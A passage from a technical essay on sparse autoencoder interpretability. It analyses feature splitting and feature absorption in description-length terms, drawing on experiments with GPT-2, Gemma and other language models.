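Their penalties on subcomponents would not rule it out. One penalty counts the subcomponents that matter for each token. Another grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a subcomponent matters, to separate unrelated functions that share a rank-one matrix. Bushnaq's team argues for the second penalty on the grounds that rounding errors in a frequently used subcomponent do more total damage, so its weights need more bits of precision. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent used *m* times needs an extra ½ log₂ *m* bits per weight, which resembles the rule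 Ramírez and Sapiro used for atoms.

But the penalty counts that precision at every use. For 1,000 coloured shapes, with each combination appearing ten times, the penalty is 13.3 per picture for the compositional components and 3.5 for the pair components. Both penalties are lower for the lookup table, so excluding it depends entirely on the ablation test.

In the language model, the decomposition only partly passes that test. The divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 with 20 steps of adversarial search and 40 with 320 steps, so combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can still ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary could add up many tiny interference effects that normally cancel, but they haven't settled how much robustness is enough. Accuracy is also limited. Using only the subcomponents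 marked as important, the model did about as well as the original had after 12% of its training.

It's also unclear whether the whole description is shorter than the network. Each subcomponent contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so the 10,000 in use hold between 15 and 38 million, while the original matrices hold about 28 million. The description is clearly shorter for a single token, which uses 205 subcomponents holding at most 0.8 million numbers. This fits both Erik's doubt about describing the network alone and Sharkey's reply that the thing to describe is the network together with its data.

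Bushnaq and colleagues raise a related concern that their method finds short descriptions of the weights used on an input, which is only a proxy for finding a short description of the computation. Their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but one can't calculate the model's output from them alone. The method also lacks a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

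The final step uses description length again. It merges subcomponents from different matrices into larger components, step by step, until the description length reaches its minimum. The subcomponents were usually interpretable without grouping, so the team has rarely used the groups and has not carefully tuned the setting that trades the number of components against their complexity. The procedure also considers only subcomponents that matter at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms such as induction heads, which copy earlier patterns in the text and may use different subcomponents at different tokens.

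The ablation test seems to keep the number of subcomponents in use from growing with the number available, which a penalty on active latents does not do. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens, with roughly the same sparsity and accuracy. When they gave transcoders 32,000 latents instead of 4,000, nearly all the additional latents were used.

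## Feature splitting as a limited form of the same pressure

The extra latents in a larger dictionary can represent features that a smaller one missed, or they can split features that the smaller one already represented. A split dictionary may be very far from a lookup table, but the simplest kind of split lowers L0 in the same way, by replacing two active latents with one.

### Two features and their conjunction

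Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse the smallest case, in which a datapoint contains feature A, feature B, both or neither, and each feature adds a fixed vector. One dictionary has a latent for each feature, and both fire when both features are present. A split dictionary has three latents that never fire together: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both, whose atom points along the sum of the two vectors. Both dictionaries reconstruct all four combinations exactly.

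An ordinary encoder can produce this split. If A and B equal 1 when present and 0 when absent, and their vectors are at right angles, the three latents can compute ReLU(A − B), ReLU(B − A) and a multiple of ReLU(A + B − 1).

Let *p*_A and *p*_B be the fractions of datapoints that contain each feature, and *p*_AB the fraction that contain both. L0 is *p*_A + *p*_B without the split and *p*_A + *p*_B − *p*_AB with it, so splitting lowers L0 whenever the features ever occur together. The activation bits may rise or fall. Suppose each feature is present in 10% of datapoints and has a fixed strength, so there are no value bits:

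| Datapoints with both features | L0, two latents | L0, split | Independent coding, two latents | Independent coding, split | Joint code, either dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent features) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

If the features are independent, the split makes the message longer, because the sender has to encode a third latent that is almost never active. If they usually occur together, one latent can represent both, and the split shortens the message by about a quarter of a bit per datapoint. Ayonrinde and colleagues show where the split starts to shorten the message for two equally common features. If each feature is present in 10% of datapoints, this happens when about 2.5% contain both, a correlation of only 0.16. If the features are rare, it happens when they occur together more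 than about *e* (2.7) times as often as they would by chance.

The conjunction latent saves bits only because independent coding ignores the correlation between A and B. With a joint code, the sender states whether A is present and then encodes B using the probability that applies in that case. The two-latent dictionary then needs 0.680 bits, slightly less than the split dictionary needs with independent coding. The receiver needs three probabilities under either scheme, but the split dictionary also needs a third atom.

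### Paying for the third atom

If the third atom for the correlated pair takes 6,144 bits to describe, as a GPT-2 atom did in the earlier calculation, adding it shortens the total description after about 24,000 datapoints. In a dataset of 300 million, a saving of about 0.00002 bits per datapoint would be enough.

This allows for a lot of splitting. In the GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, the average latent is active on 0.26% of tokens. Two unrelated latents this active fire together about 2,000 times in 300 million tokens. If we ignore how strongly they fire, adding an atom for a pair shortens the message once the two fire together about 4.4 times that often. Language has many such pairs, since words on the same topic tend to appear together. There are 312 million pairs, so if 1% reached that threshold, the dictionary could gain three million atoms. The savings from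 different pairs overlap, so the true number would be lower.

Even three million extra atoms would be only 1% of the lookup table's 300 million, and the number of pairs stays fixed as the dataset grows. A one-off penalty for each atom therefore stops a dictionary from growing in step with the data, but does little to limit splitting before that.

The limit is weaker still if the sender can describe an atom in terms of others. The atom for A and B together is the sum of two atoms the receiver already has, so the sender can transmit two indices, about 29 bits, instead of 768 coordinates. Splitting the correlated pair then reduces the total description length after about 115 datapoints.

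Atoms in trained dictionaries seem to be only partly sums of this kind. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, to reconstruct the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 dictionary. It used about four latents per atom and explained 55% of the atoms' variance. Leask and colleagues interpret the atoms as compositions of concepts, which a penalty on active latents would encourage.

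But this decomposition barely reduces storage. If the coordinates are Gaussian, explaining 55% of the variance saves about 450 bits per atom at the same precision. Specifying the four latents and their values takes about 70 bits, and each atom's share of the second dictionary takes another 288. The net saving is less than 100 bits out of 6,144.

### One feature, many latents

A dictionary can also split a single feature into narrower versions. Suppose ten latents, each active on a different 1% of datapoints, replace one latent active on 10%. L0 stays the same, since one latent still fires whenever the feature is present. But if each latent is coded independently, the index bits rise from 0.469 to 0.808 per datapoint, or by 3.4 bits for each datapoint that contains the feature.

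The split must save at least that many bits elsewhere by describing the data better. An active latent in the GPT-2 autoencoder takes 21.6 bits, so the narrower latents would offset their longer indices if they made one other latent unnecessary in about one use out of six. Unlike L0, activation bits therefore penalize a split that doesn't improve the description.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) reports a split that seems to add very little. The paper studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. To find it, the model uses the order of the names, which has two possible values (the answer comes before or after the other name).

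In one attention head involved in this task, autoencoders trained on such sentences regularly spread this two-valued property over ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences with the same name order. The groups mostly didn't overlap, and the researchers could find no clear meaning in them. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds or on different training sets produced latents that were more similar than chance would explain, so the groups were not purely the result of overfitting in one training run.

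Makelov and colleagues tested whether the loss itself could favour such a split, using a dataset with exactly two clusters in 100 dimensions. The cluster centres lie at a distance of 2 on opposite sides of the origin, and each datapoint is a centre plus random noise. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each centre, and training with only two latents finds it for a range of L1 penalties.

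They compared the best version of this two-latent dictionary with one of 1,000 latents whose encoder weights they drew at random from a scaled-down copy of the data distribution. They didn't train the 1,000 directions, but only tuned the scale for each penalty and gave every latent the same threshold. The random dictionary still had the lower loss at every penalty up to about 7, beyond which the two-latent dictionary hardly ever fires. When they trained autoencoders with many latents on the same data, the autoencoders also learned to use many of those latents.

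Makelov and colleagues chose the 1,000 latents independently of the data used to estimate the loss, so the latents do not store particular datapoints, and their advantage holds however many new datapoints are drawn. Testing on held-out data therefore wouldn't expose this kind of splitting, and in a large dataset the dictionary bits for 998 extra atoms would be a small part of the total description length.

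The toy data are unusually favourable to splitting. The average squared length of a datapoint is 104, and the line through the two centres accounts for only 5 of that. Two latents on that line leave at least 95% of the squared length unexplained, so a larger dictionary has a lot of noise to fit. The experiment shows that the loss can favour many latents when the data have only two clusters. It doesn't show how often this happens in language models, where researchers don't know which part of the variation is noise.

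### More specific latents in larger dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues saw splitting in dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same one-layer language model. Their example is base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

The three latents in the middle dictionary looked redundant at first. One fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. Their predictions for the next token were nearly the same, except that the digit latent gave less weight to further digits. This difference is useful to the model because the tokenizer normally merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so a token that ends in a digit is rarely followed by another digit.

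The third latent followed no obvious rule. A clue came from the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The team decoded the strings that activated each latent most strongly, and only the third latent's strings contained readable text. The language model therefore distinguishes base64 that encodes text from other base64, a distinction the researchers hadn't thought to look for.

Other splits followed the subject of the text. A latent in the smallest dictionary fired on "the" in mathematical writing and raised the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The largest of the three dictionaries had a version of this latent for machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for abstract algebra, which did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". Latents could both split and merge between a smaller dictionary and a larger one, so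 the refinement did not form a neat tree.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that dictionary learning would return an idealized set of features if the dictionary could be any size. They propose that these features form clusters with similar directions, and that a small dictionary summarizes each cluster with one latent. If so, the exact size of the dictionary matters less, because a smaller one gives a coarser summary of the same features. However, the loss alone would allow splitting to continue until the dictionary is a lookup table, so the conjecture holds only if the encoder or the training procedure stops splitting at the idealized set.

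### Features that curve

Some features have more than two values and don't lie along a single line. For example, Engels and colleagues (2025, reviewed by Shi and colleagues) found the days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2. A dictionary can represent every point on a circle with a few latents whose atoms span the plane, or with many latents that each fire on a short arc.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle. As they added latents, each one covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until it levelled off after dozens of latents. On hollow spheres in higher dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

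One concern is that splitting a common feature across several latents could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. If every feature is either present or absent, *N* latents are best used to represent the *N* most common features, so each extra latent represents a new one. But if a common feature is curved, giving it another latent may lower the loss more than giving a rare feature its first.

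Michaud and colleagues describe this competition with two exponents. The frequency of the *i*th most common feature is proportional to *i* raised to the power −(1 + α), and the loss on a feature with *n* latents is proportional to *n* raised to the power −β. When β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

and so falls further and further behind the number of latents. In a simulation with α = 0.5, they made only the most common feature curved. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to that single curved feature.

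The paper leaves open whether real autoencoders behave this way. One estimate of α comes from how quickly firing rates fall from the most to the least active latents in autoencoders for Google's Gemma. The measured slopes were 0.57 and 0.74, from which the paper infers an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. By the paper's own formula, though, the slope should be 1 + α, so these values would make α negative, which the model does not allow. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, gives 0.07 to 0.34. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. If all features had that β, ten times as many latents would capture between 6 and 9.6 times as many features, a much milder loss than in the simulation.

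The shape of the features matters more than these estimates. When Michaud and colleagues varied the points' distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. They consider varying distances more realistic because features in a network are active to different degrees.

The tiling may stop because of the limits of a ReLU encoder, discussed earlier. A latent needs a threshold to fire on only a short arc. With the same threshold, it fires on a longer arc for points farther from the centre and may not fire at all for points closer in. Michaud and colleagues found the plateau with both ReLU and JumpReLU. A TopK encoder might not have it, because it keeps the largest latents, and doubling a datapoint's length need not change which ones are largest.

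Tests on language models give mixed evidence. If many latents tiled a simple curve, their atoms would point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few atoms this closely aligned in the Gemma autoencoders. In one dictionary with about 262,000 latents, some had an extremely close neighbour, but that neighbour was dead, so the pair wasn't jointly covering a curve.

According to Shi and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found that five autoencoder designs spread curved features in Llama-3.1-8B over many more latents than the features have dimensions. For the curve that represents years, most dictionaries learned some latents for decades and others for the last digit. These latents are more reusable than a latent for each year, because a latent for years ending in 7 can be used in every decade.

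### Does the number of latents level off?

For its parity experiment, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on three tasks, each of which was to classify the number of ones among four bits as odd or even. It then trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents on the hidden neurons' activations, with L1 penalties from 0.01 to 10. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionaries grew. With a penalty of 0.01 it was still growing at the largest size, and with a penalty of 10 the features almost disappeared.

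A weaker penalty leads to more splitting, even though it proportionally reduces the saving from merging two active latents. Dorrell's test for adding a latent suggests that this happens because the error needed to justify one is proportional to the penalty. With a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.1, errors a tenth as large justify adding a latent.

The plateau is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because the study measured an "effective" number of features instead of counting latents directly. It calculated each latent's share of the total activity and converted the entropy of those shares into the effective number. If 50 latents are equally active, the effective number is 50, but a latent that rarely fires adds almost nothing. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 active latents amounted to only 5,600 effective features. A dictionary could therefore add many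 narrow latents while the effective number stayed nearly flat.

The study also used the same weights for the encoder and decoder, which made some splits difficult. In the example with A and B, the latent for A without B needs a negative encoder weight on B, but its atom must be the vector for A alone. With shared weights and vectors at right angles, that latent responds equally to A alone and to A with B, so the exact three-way split is impossible. The plateau might not appear in autoencoders with separate encoder weights, which are the usual kind.

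### Does splitting lead to a lookup table?

Several of these results suggest the same pressure toward memorization. Latents become more specific as dictionaries grow, and the latents for name order in GPT-2 divide sentences into small groups with no evident meaning, much as a coarse lookup table would. Bricken and colleagues also found latents that respond to specific longer token sequences, although they suggest that the language model itself may have memorized those sequences.

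A latent can become much narrower and still fire many times. The average latent in the GPT-2 autoencoder fires about 780,000 times in 300 million tokens. With 16 million latents and the same L0, the average latent would still fire about 1,200 times, while a lookup table uses each latent once.

The GPT-2 naming task gives a more direct comparison. Makelov and colleagues used 216 names in two possible orders, which allows about 93,000 combinations. They point out that a dictionary with one latent per combination would be useless for editing the model's behaviour, because changing a single name would mean replacing the whole description. Most of their autoencoders instead resembled a scheme in which each latent stands for a small, overlapping group of names, and several latents together identify a name.

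In the attention head with the split name order, many of the dictionaries had about as many latents for individual answer names as there were names, and each could be used in any sentence with that answer. But for the other name in the sentence, the researchers found at most 22 such latents, even in dictionaries with up to 8,192 latents. About 500 would have been enough to represent both names and their order. Some latents split name order even though the dictionary still lacked latents for most of the non-answer names.

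Larger dictionaries also capture information that smaller ones miss. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Leask's team added latents from a large dictionary to a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding all the latents that had no close match in the smaller dictionary reduced its squared error by about 10%. If the larger dictionary had only split existing latents into near-copies, adding them would have helped little. In models trained on board games, where researchers know the state of the board, dictionaries with 8,192 latents also captured that state better than those with 4,096.

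The evidence suggests that widening a dictionary adds rare features, divides common ones, and fits some variation that may have no meaning. None of these experiments found a dictionary close to one latent per datapoint. But they all used far fewer latents than datapoints or possible inputs, so they can't show where splitting would stop without that limit.

### Which splits reveal something?

Researchers disagree about even the standard example of feature splitting. Large dictionaries contain many latents for the token "P" at the start of a word, each for a different context. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider this splitting undesirable because it uses up the dictionary without explaining more. Bricken and colleagues find the broad "P" latent stranger than the narrow ones. A model can learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without using this layer, so using the layer's capacity for a feature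 that only detects the letter would help little. The narrow latents make more sense to them because they affect the model's predictions differently.

A description length that covers only the activations can't settle this. A conjunction latent shortens the code when two features often coincide in the data, even if the network handles them separately. And if the network treats a rare combination specially, as the network with randomly labelled shapes did, independent coding may exclude the latent that would explain its behaviour.

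A better test is whether the narrower latents have different effects later in the network. The latents for "the" in machine learning and in abstract algebra pass this test because they make different words more likely. The digit latent for base64 also passes. Shi and colleagues found no study establishing that the latents that divide up name order in GPT-2 have distinct roles.

Training can include a similar test. In a 2024 study by Braun and other researchers, also described by Shi and colleagues, an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for the direction in which one layer's activations varied most. Changing the activations along that direction had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. An autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations used two latents for the same direction. A drawback of training on the output alone was that autoencoders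 with different random seeds learned different latents.

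## Feature absorption and why dictionary size does not decide it

A general latent can also stay in the dictionary but become unreliable. In feature absorption, the latent for words starting with S can fail to fire on "short" because the atom for "short" already includes the "starts with S" direction. The reconstruction is the same, with one active latent instead of two. Someone who looks only at the tokens where the general latent fires would miss the exception.

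The three-way split of features A and B in the previous section needed a third atom, but absorption leaves the dictionary at two. Dictionary bits therefore can't favour the version with absorption or the one without it.

### Measuring absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for such exceptions in Google's Gemma-2-2B. They studied tokens' first letters because the right answer is known for every token. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict each token's first letter from the model's activations, then found the latent that best matched each probe. No autoencoder's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did.

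One latent in an early layer was a fairly good detector of tokens starting with S, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the first latent's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount along that direction. Switching it off affected the model's spelling answer far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from its atom, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect, so the model was getting the first letter of "short" from this latent.

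To measure how common this is, they collected tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fired. A letter can have several main latents because some dictionaries split "starts with L" into capital and lowercase. A token counts as absorbed if one other latent affects the answer clearly more than the rest do and that latent's atom points at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens starting with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

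The researchers set the thresholds by inspecting examples. They think the rate is probably an underestimate because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or in which the main latent still fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17, where attention has already copied the letter to a later token.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and a smaller number they trained on Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. The effect of width need not conflict with the two-atom comparison, because a small dictionary may have no latent for "short" that could absorb the letter. Widening the dictionary adds specific latents, and the sparsity penalty then favors solutions in which they absorb the general meaning.

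Changing L0 didn't solve the problem either. At low L0, the first-letter latents missed many tokens they should have fired on, while at high L0 they fired on many tokens that start with other letters. Chanin's team warn that missed tokens matter most when a latent has to catch every case of something, such as biased or deceptive behaviour.

### Why the penalty falls

The same paper includes a toy experiment with four features at right angles to one another and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each latent learned one feature. When the researchers changed one feature so that it occurred only together with a more common one, its latent absorbed the common feature, even though the dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were features.

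A short proof explains the result. Let *f*₁ be the direction of the general feature and *f*₂ that of the specific one, both of length 1 and at right angles. A number δ between 0 and 1 measures how much the specific latent absorbs. The encoder weights of the general latent are *f*₁ − δ*f*₂, and the specific latent's atom is *f*₂ + δ*f*₁. When both features are present, the latents have values 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

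$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2$$

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the two latent values sum to 2 − δ. Increasing δ therefore lowers the L1 penalty on datapoints that contain both features and changes nothing on the others.

This version of the proof exaggerates the saving because it lets the specific atom grow longer than 1. If the atom's length is fixed at 1, the specific latent's value must rise to √(1 + δ²), so full absorption lowers the sum from 2 to 1.41 rather than 1. The sum still falls at every step, so gradient descent can reach absorption gradually without first finding a new atom.

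Absorption is often only partial. When Chanin's team varied the general feature's strength, its latent no longer always turned off in the presence of the specific feature. With both features at strength 1, the general latent had a value of 0.22, compared with 1 when the general feature occurred alone. It turned off only when the general feature was weaker. A merged atom fixes the ratio between the two features, so the autoencoder needs the general latent to correct it. The team also found weak absorption when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

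Partial absorption lowers L1 but not L0, because the general latent still fires. Only full absorption, when the general latent doesn't fire, reduces the number of bits needed to specify which latents are active.

### Animals and birds in bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate hierarchical features with "animal" and "bird". Suppose 10% of datapoints contain an animal and 5% contain a bird, and every bird is an animal. If each feature has a fixed strength, there are no value bits. A second version divides the animals into ten kinds that never occur together, each present in 1% of datapoints. If the latents for all ten kinds absorb "animal", the general latent never fires.

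| Dictionary and code | L0, birds only | Bits, birds only | L0, ten kinds | Bits, ten kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption, independent coding | 0.15 | 0.755 | 0.20 | 1.277 |
| Absorption, independent coding | 0.10 | 0.573 | 0.10 | 0.808 |
| No absorption, each kind coded only when "animal" is active | 0.15 | 0.569 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| Joint code, with or without absorption | 0.15 or 0.10 | 0.569 | 0.20 or 0.10 | 0.801 |

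With independent coding, absorption by the "bird" latent saves 0.183 bits per datapoint, or 3.7 bits for each bird. If *p*_A and *p*_B are the fractions of datapoints with an animal and a bird, the saving is

$$H(p_A)-H(p_A-p_B)$$

The entropy *H* rises with *p* up to one half, so the saving is positive whenever the general feature is present in less than half of the datapoints. Independent coding therefore rewards absorption for practically every sparse feature, whereas in feature splitting it rewarded a conjunction latent only if the two features were sufficiently correlated. For very common features, absorption can instead increase the description length. If 90% of datapoints contained an animal, absorption by "bird" would add 0.14 bits, although it would still lower L0.

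Conditional coding uses the fact that every bird is an animal. The sender first states whether "animal" is active, and states whether "bird" is active only if "animal" is. This takes 0.469 bits for "animal" and an average of 0.1 bits for "bird", because one datapoint in ten is an animal and needs one more bit to specify whether it is a bird, which is equally likely either way. The total of 0.569 bits is slightly less than the absorbed dictionary needs with independent coding. No code can do better, since 0.569 bits is the entropy of the three possible cases (no animal, a bird or another animal).

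With ten kinds of animal, the conditional coding that Ayonrinde and colleagues propose still rewards absorption. After stating that an animal is present, the sender encodes a separate yes or no for each kind, even though only one can be present. This takes 0.938 bits, compared with 0.808 for the absorbed dictionary. The reward disappears only if the sender also encodes the kind as a single choice out of ten, which lowers the total to 0.801 bits. A code for hierarchical features therefore has to capture how the children exclude one another as well as how they depend on the parent.

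### What the extra connections cost

Suppose *m* latents in the next layer depend on whether an animal is present. Without absorption, they need *m* connections, all from the "animal" latent. If *k* specific latents absorb "animal", each of the *m* later latents also needs a connection from each of those *k*, for a total of *m*(*k* + 1). The difference shows only in the number of distinct connections, because on any one bird the later latents still get the information from a single latent.

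At 37 bits per connection, the figure calculated earlier for dictionaries of 25,000 latents, absorption by "bird" adds 37*m* bits. Even if all 25,000 latents in the next layer used "animal", this would add 0.93 million bits. Over 300 million datapoints, absorption saves 55 million activation bits under independent coding, so the extra connection bits would offset less than 2% of the saving.

Connection bits matter more for rare features. If the general feature is present in 10% of datapoints, absorption by a rare specific latent saves about 3.2 bits each time that latent fires. The specific latent then has to fire about 12 times to offset the connection bits for each later latent that uses the general feature. A word that makes up one in a million tokens would occur 300 times in the dataset, so connection bits would prevent absorption if more than about 25 later latents used the word's first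 letter. But an average latent in the GPT-2 autoencoder fires about 780,000 times, which would offset the bits for 66,000 connections, more than there are latents in the next layer.

With a joint code, both dictionaries need the same number of activation bits and dictionary bits. The dictionary without absorption has the shorter total description because it needs fewer connection bits, even if only one later latent uses "animal".

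### Absorption as a set of exclusive categories

Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that fires only when another one fires. This applies directly to "bird" and "animal". The result is more general than the proof by Chanin's team, which assumes that the two directions are at right angles. In Dorrell's result, the pair is unstable at any angle unless the directions are identical.

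A dictionary can remove the overlap in two ways. In feature splitting, it has a separate latent for each kind of animal. In absorption, it has latents for only some kinds, and the general latent covers the rest. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as feature splitting with a category for "none of the others". Each new specific latent can shrink that category. If this continued until every specific latent covered one datapoint, the dictionary would be a lookup table.

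Leaving "bird" out of the dictionary also distorts "animal". Dorrell shows that an optimal atom for "animal" then has to tilt towards the missing bird direction, even if the two directions are unrelated. This happens because the bird direction appears only when "animal" is already active, so the "animal" latent can reconstruct part of it without firing on any other datapoints.

### When the children disappear instead

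Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for something close to the opposite of what Chanin's team describe, where the specific latents survive and the general one fails to fire on some inputs where it should. In *HiPACE*, the latents for apple, banana and pear collapse into a single latent for fruit, so the dictionary loses the specific features.

Their model gives all the children a common direction of length 1. Each child also has its own direction of length α, at right angles to the common one and to those of the other children. Suppose *k* children are present and each active latent costs λ. Representing the children separately is exact and costs λ*k*. Using only the common direction costs λ for one latent, plus an error of α² for each child. The common direction is cheaper when

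$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The penalty needed to merge children falls as more of them are present together. If α² is 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five.

This boundary applies only when the dictionary is limited. With a separate atom for every combination of children, the autoencoder could reconstruct each datapoint exactly with one active latent. Its loss would then be λ, and when two or more children are present, that is lower than the loss of either other option at any penalty. Eight children have 255 combinations, so a larger dictionary could avoid the choice that Zhang and colleagues analyse.

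The evidence for the boundary is strongest on artificial data. The predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings. However, this check scored the two options for each generated sample, so it tests the formula and not what an autoencoder learns. Trained TopK autoencoders matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

For a real model, they took families of nouns from WordNet and compared the atoms of an autoencoder for Pythia-160m with each family's common direction and its members' individual directions. The atoms tended to match the common direction better in families with a lower predicted threshold. On families not used to develop the measure, the correlations after adjusting for family size were −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. But with family size fixed, the predicted threshold depends only on α². The correlations therefore mainly show that dictionaries favour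 the common direction when family members differ little, which could be true even if there were no boundary at the predicted threshold.

The team's preregistered test failed. It required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but they got +0.41, which they traced to an effect of family size. They developed the new measure after this test but fixed it before testing it on the new families.

### Does training reach the optimum?

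For two nested features, the best dictionary has one atom for the parent and one for the sum of parent and child. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested whether autoencoders learn such merged atoms when there are many features. He generated data from 256 features in 64 dimensions, varied how many of the 128 feature pairs were nested, and trained ordinary L1 autoencoders with different penalties and dictionary sizes.

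None of 200 training runs recovered all the true features, and none produced an atom that met Plascencia's criterion for merging two features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but most atoms weren't close to any true feature, an outcome Plascencia calls a diffuse phase. Training one group of autoencoders for twice as long barely changed the result. Another 3,300 runs used a faster and more common training procedure and covered every combination of settings in the planned experiment. They also produced no full recoveries and no merges.

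The autoencoders were not very sparse. Datapoints contained six features on average, but about 115 latents were active in the group of 256-latent dictionaries whose atoms came closest to the true features. In 64 dimensions, any sum of atoms with positive weights can be rewritten using at most 64 of them without raising the L1 penalty. The autoencoders averaged more than 64 active latents in all ten settings of the main experiment, so the encoders' codes were far from the best ones even for their own atoms. This suggests that the encoder was at least part of the problem.

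Proofs about the optimum therefore can't establish that language-model autoencoders absorb features; the evidence that they do comes from direct measurements like those by Chanin's team. Plascencia's result doesn't show that absorption is rare. His features overlapped heavily, while the toy experiment that clearly showed absorption used four features at right angles. Making a pair nested also made its child feature much rarer, from one sample in 32 to one in 1,024, so he couldn't separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity.

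A larger dictionary recovered more of the true features but still missed nearly all of them. In the main experiment's only direct comparison, doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of recovered features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

### Changing the penalty

Jin and colleagues try to remove the reward for absorption with the penalty described earlier, the square root of the sum of a latent's squared values across a training batch. Consider a batch of 100 datapoints with five birds and five other animals:

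| Share of "animal" that the "bird" latent absorbs | "Animal" latent | "Bird" latent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.16 | 2.24 | 5.40 |
| half | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| all | 2.24 | 3.16 | 5.40 |

This sum is the same for no absorption and full absorption, and it is lowest halfway between them. The method works here because it multiplies the sum by the squared cosine between the two atoms. If the directions for "animal" and "bird" are at right angles, the cosine is 0 without absorption and 0.71 with full absorption, so the full penalty rises from 0 to 2.70.

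Jin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee covers only the sum, and it depends on how often the general feature appears without the specific one. If the general feature mostly appears alone, the sum penalizes all but slight absorption. The condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 pairs of latents with absorption that they checked. In the typical pair, the general feature's squared activity on its own was about 82 times that of the specific component. At that ratio, the sum is lowest when the specific latent absorbs about a tenth of the general feature.

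In autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents, the new penalty reduced absorption and splitting without making reconstruction worse. Matryoshka autoencoders, in which smaller parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the data by themselves, had even less of both but reconstructed less accurately. The cosine weighting was also essential in practice, because without it absorption fell sharply but reconstruction became much worse. Jin and colleagues warn that their penalty may suppress distinct features that point in somewhat similar directions.

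### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) changes the architecture instead. It arranges the latents in layers and gives each latent either a parent in an earlier layer or none. A latent with a parent can fire only if the parent fires. If "animal" is the parent of "bird", the "bird" latent can't fire in place of "animal".

This rule alone wouldn't prevent absorption, because a "bird" latent without a parent could still fire by itself. The training loss therefore also requires the first layer to reconstruct the data on its own, then the first two layers together, and so on. If "animal" is in the first layer and doesn't fire on a bird, the first reconstruction misses both features instead of one. During training, the method also moves inactive children to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

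On GPT-2, this design had much less absorption than a TopK autoencoder and about as much as a Matryoshka autoencoder, while reconstructing the activations better than both. But many of its latents are dead. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the rigid tree and doubt that better assignment of children to parents would solve it.

They also show that a latent can fire only when another does without being its child in meaning. One latent responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active whenever a second latent fired on words like "Republican" and "Democrat". A conditional code would save bits by using this dependence even though the concepts are unrelated. To check for a shared meaning, Cao and colleagues train a probe for the child concept and require both atoms to point in the probe's direction.

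Describing such a tree takes few bits, since naming a parent for each of 25,000 latents adds about 365,000 bits, or 0.001 bits per token over 300 million tokens. In the trained trees, children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, much like the ten kinds of animal. Coding each child independently would therefore still waste bits, and could still make an absorbed dictionary's description look shorter.
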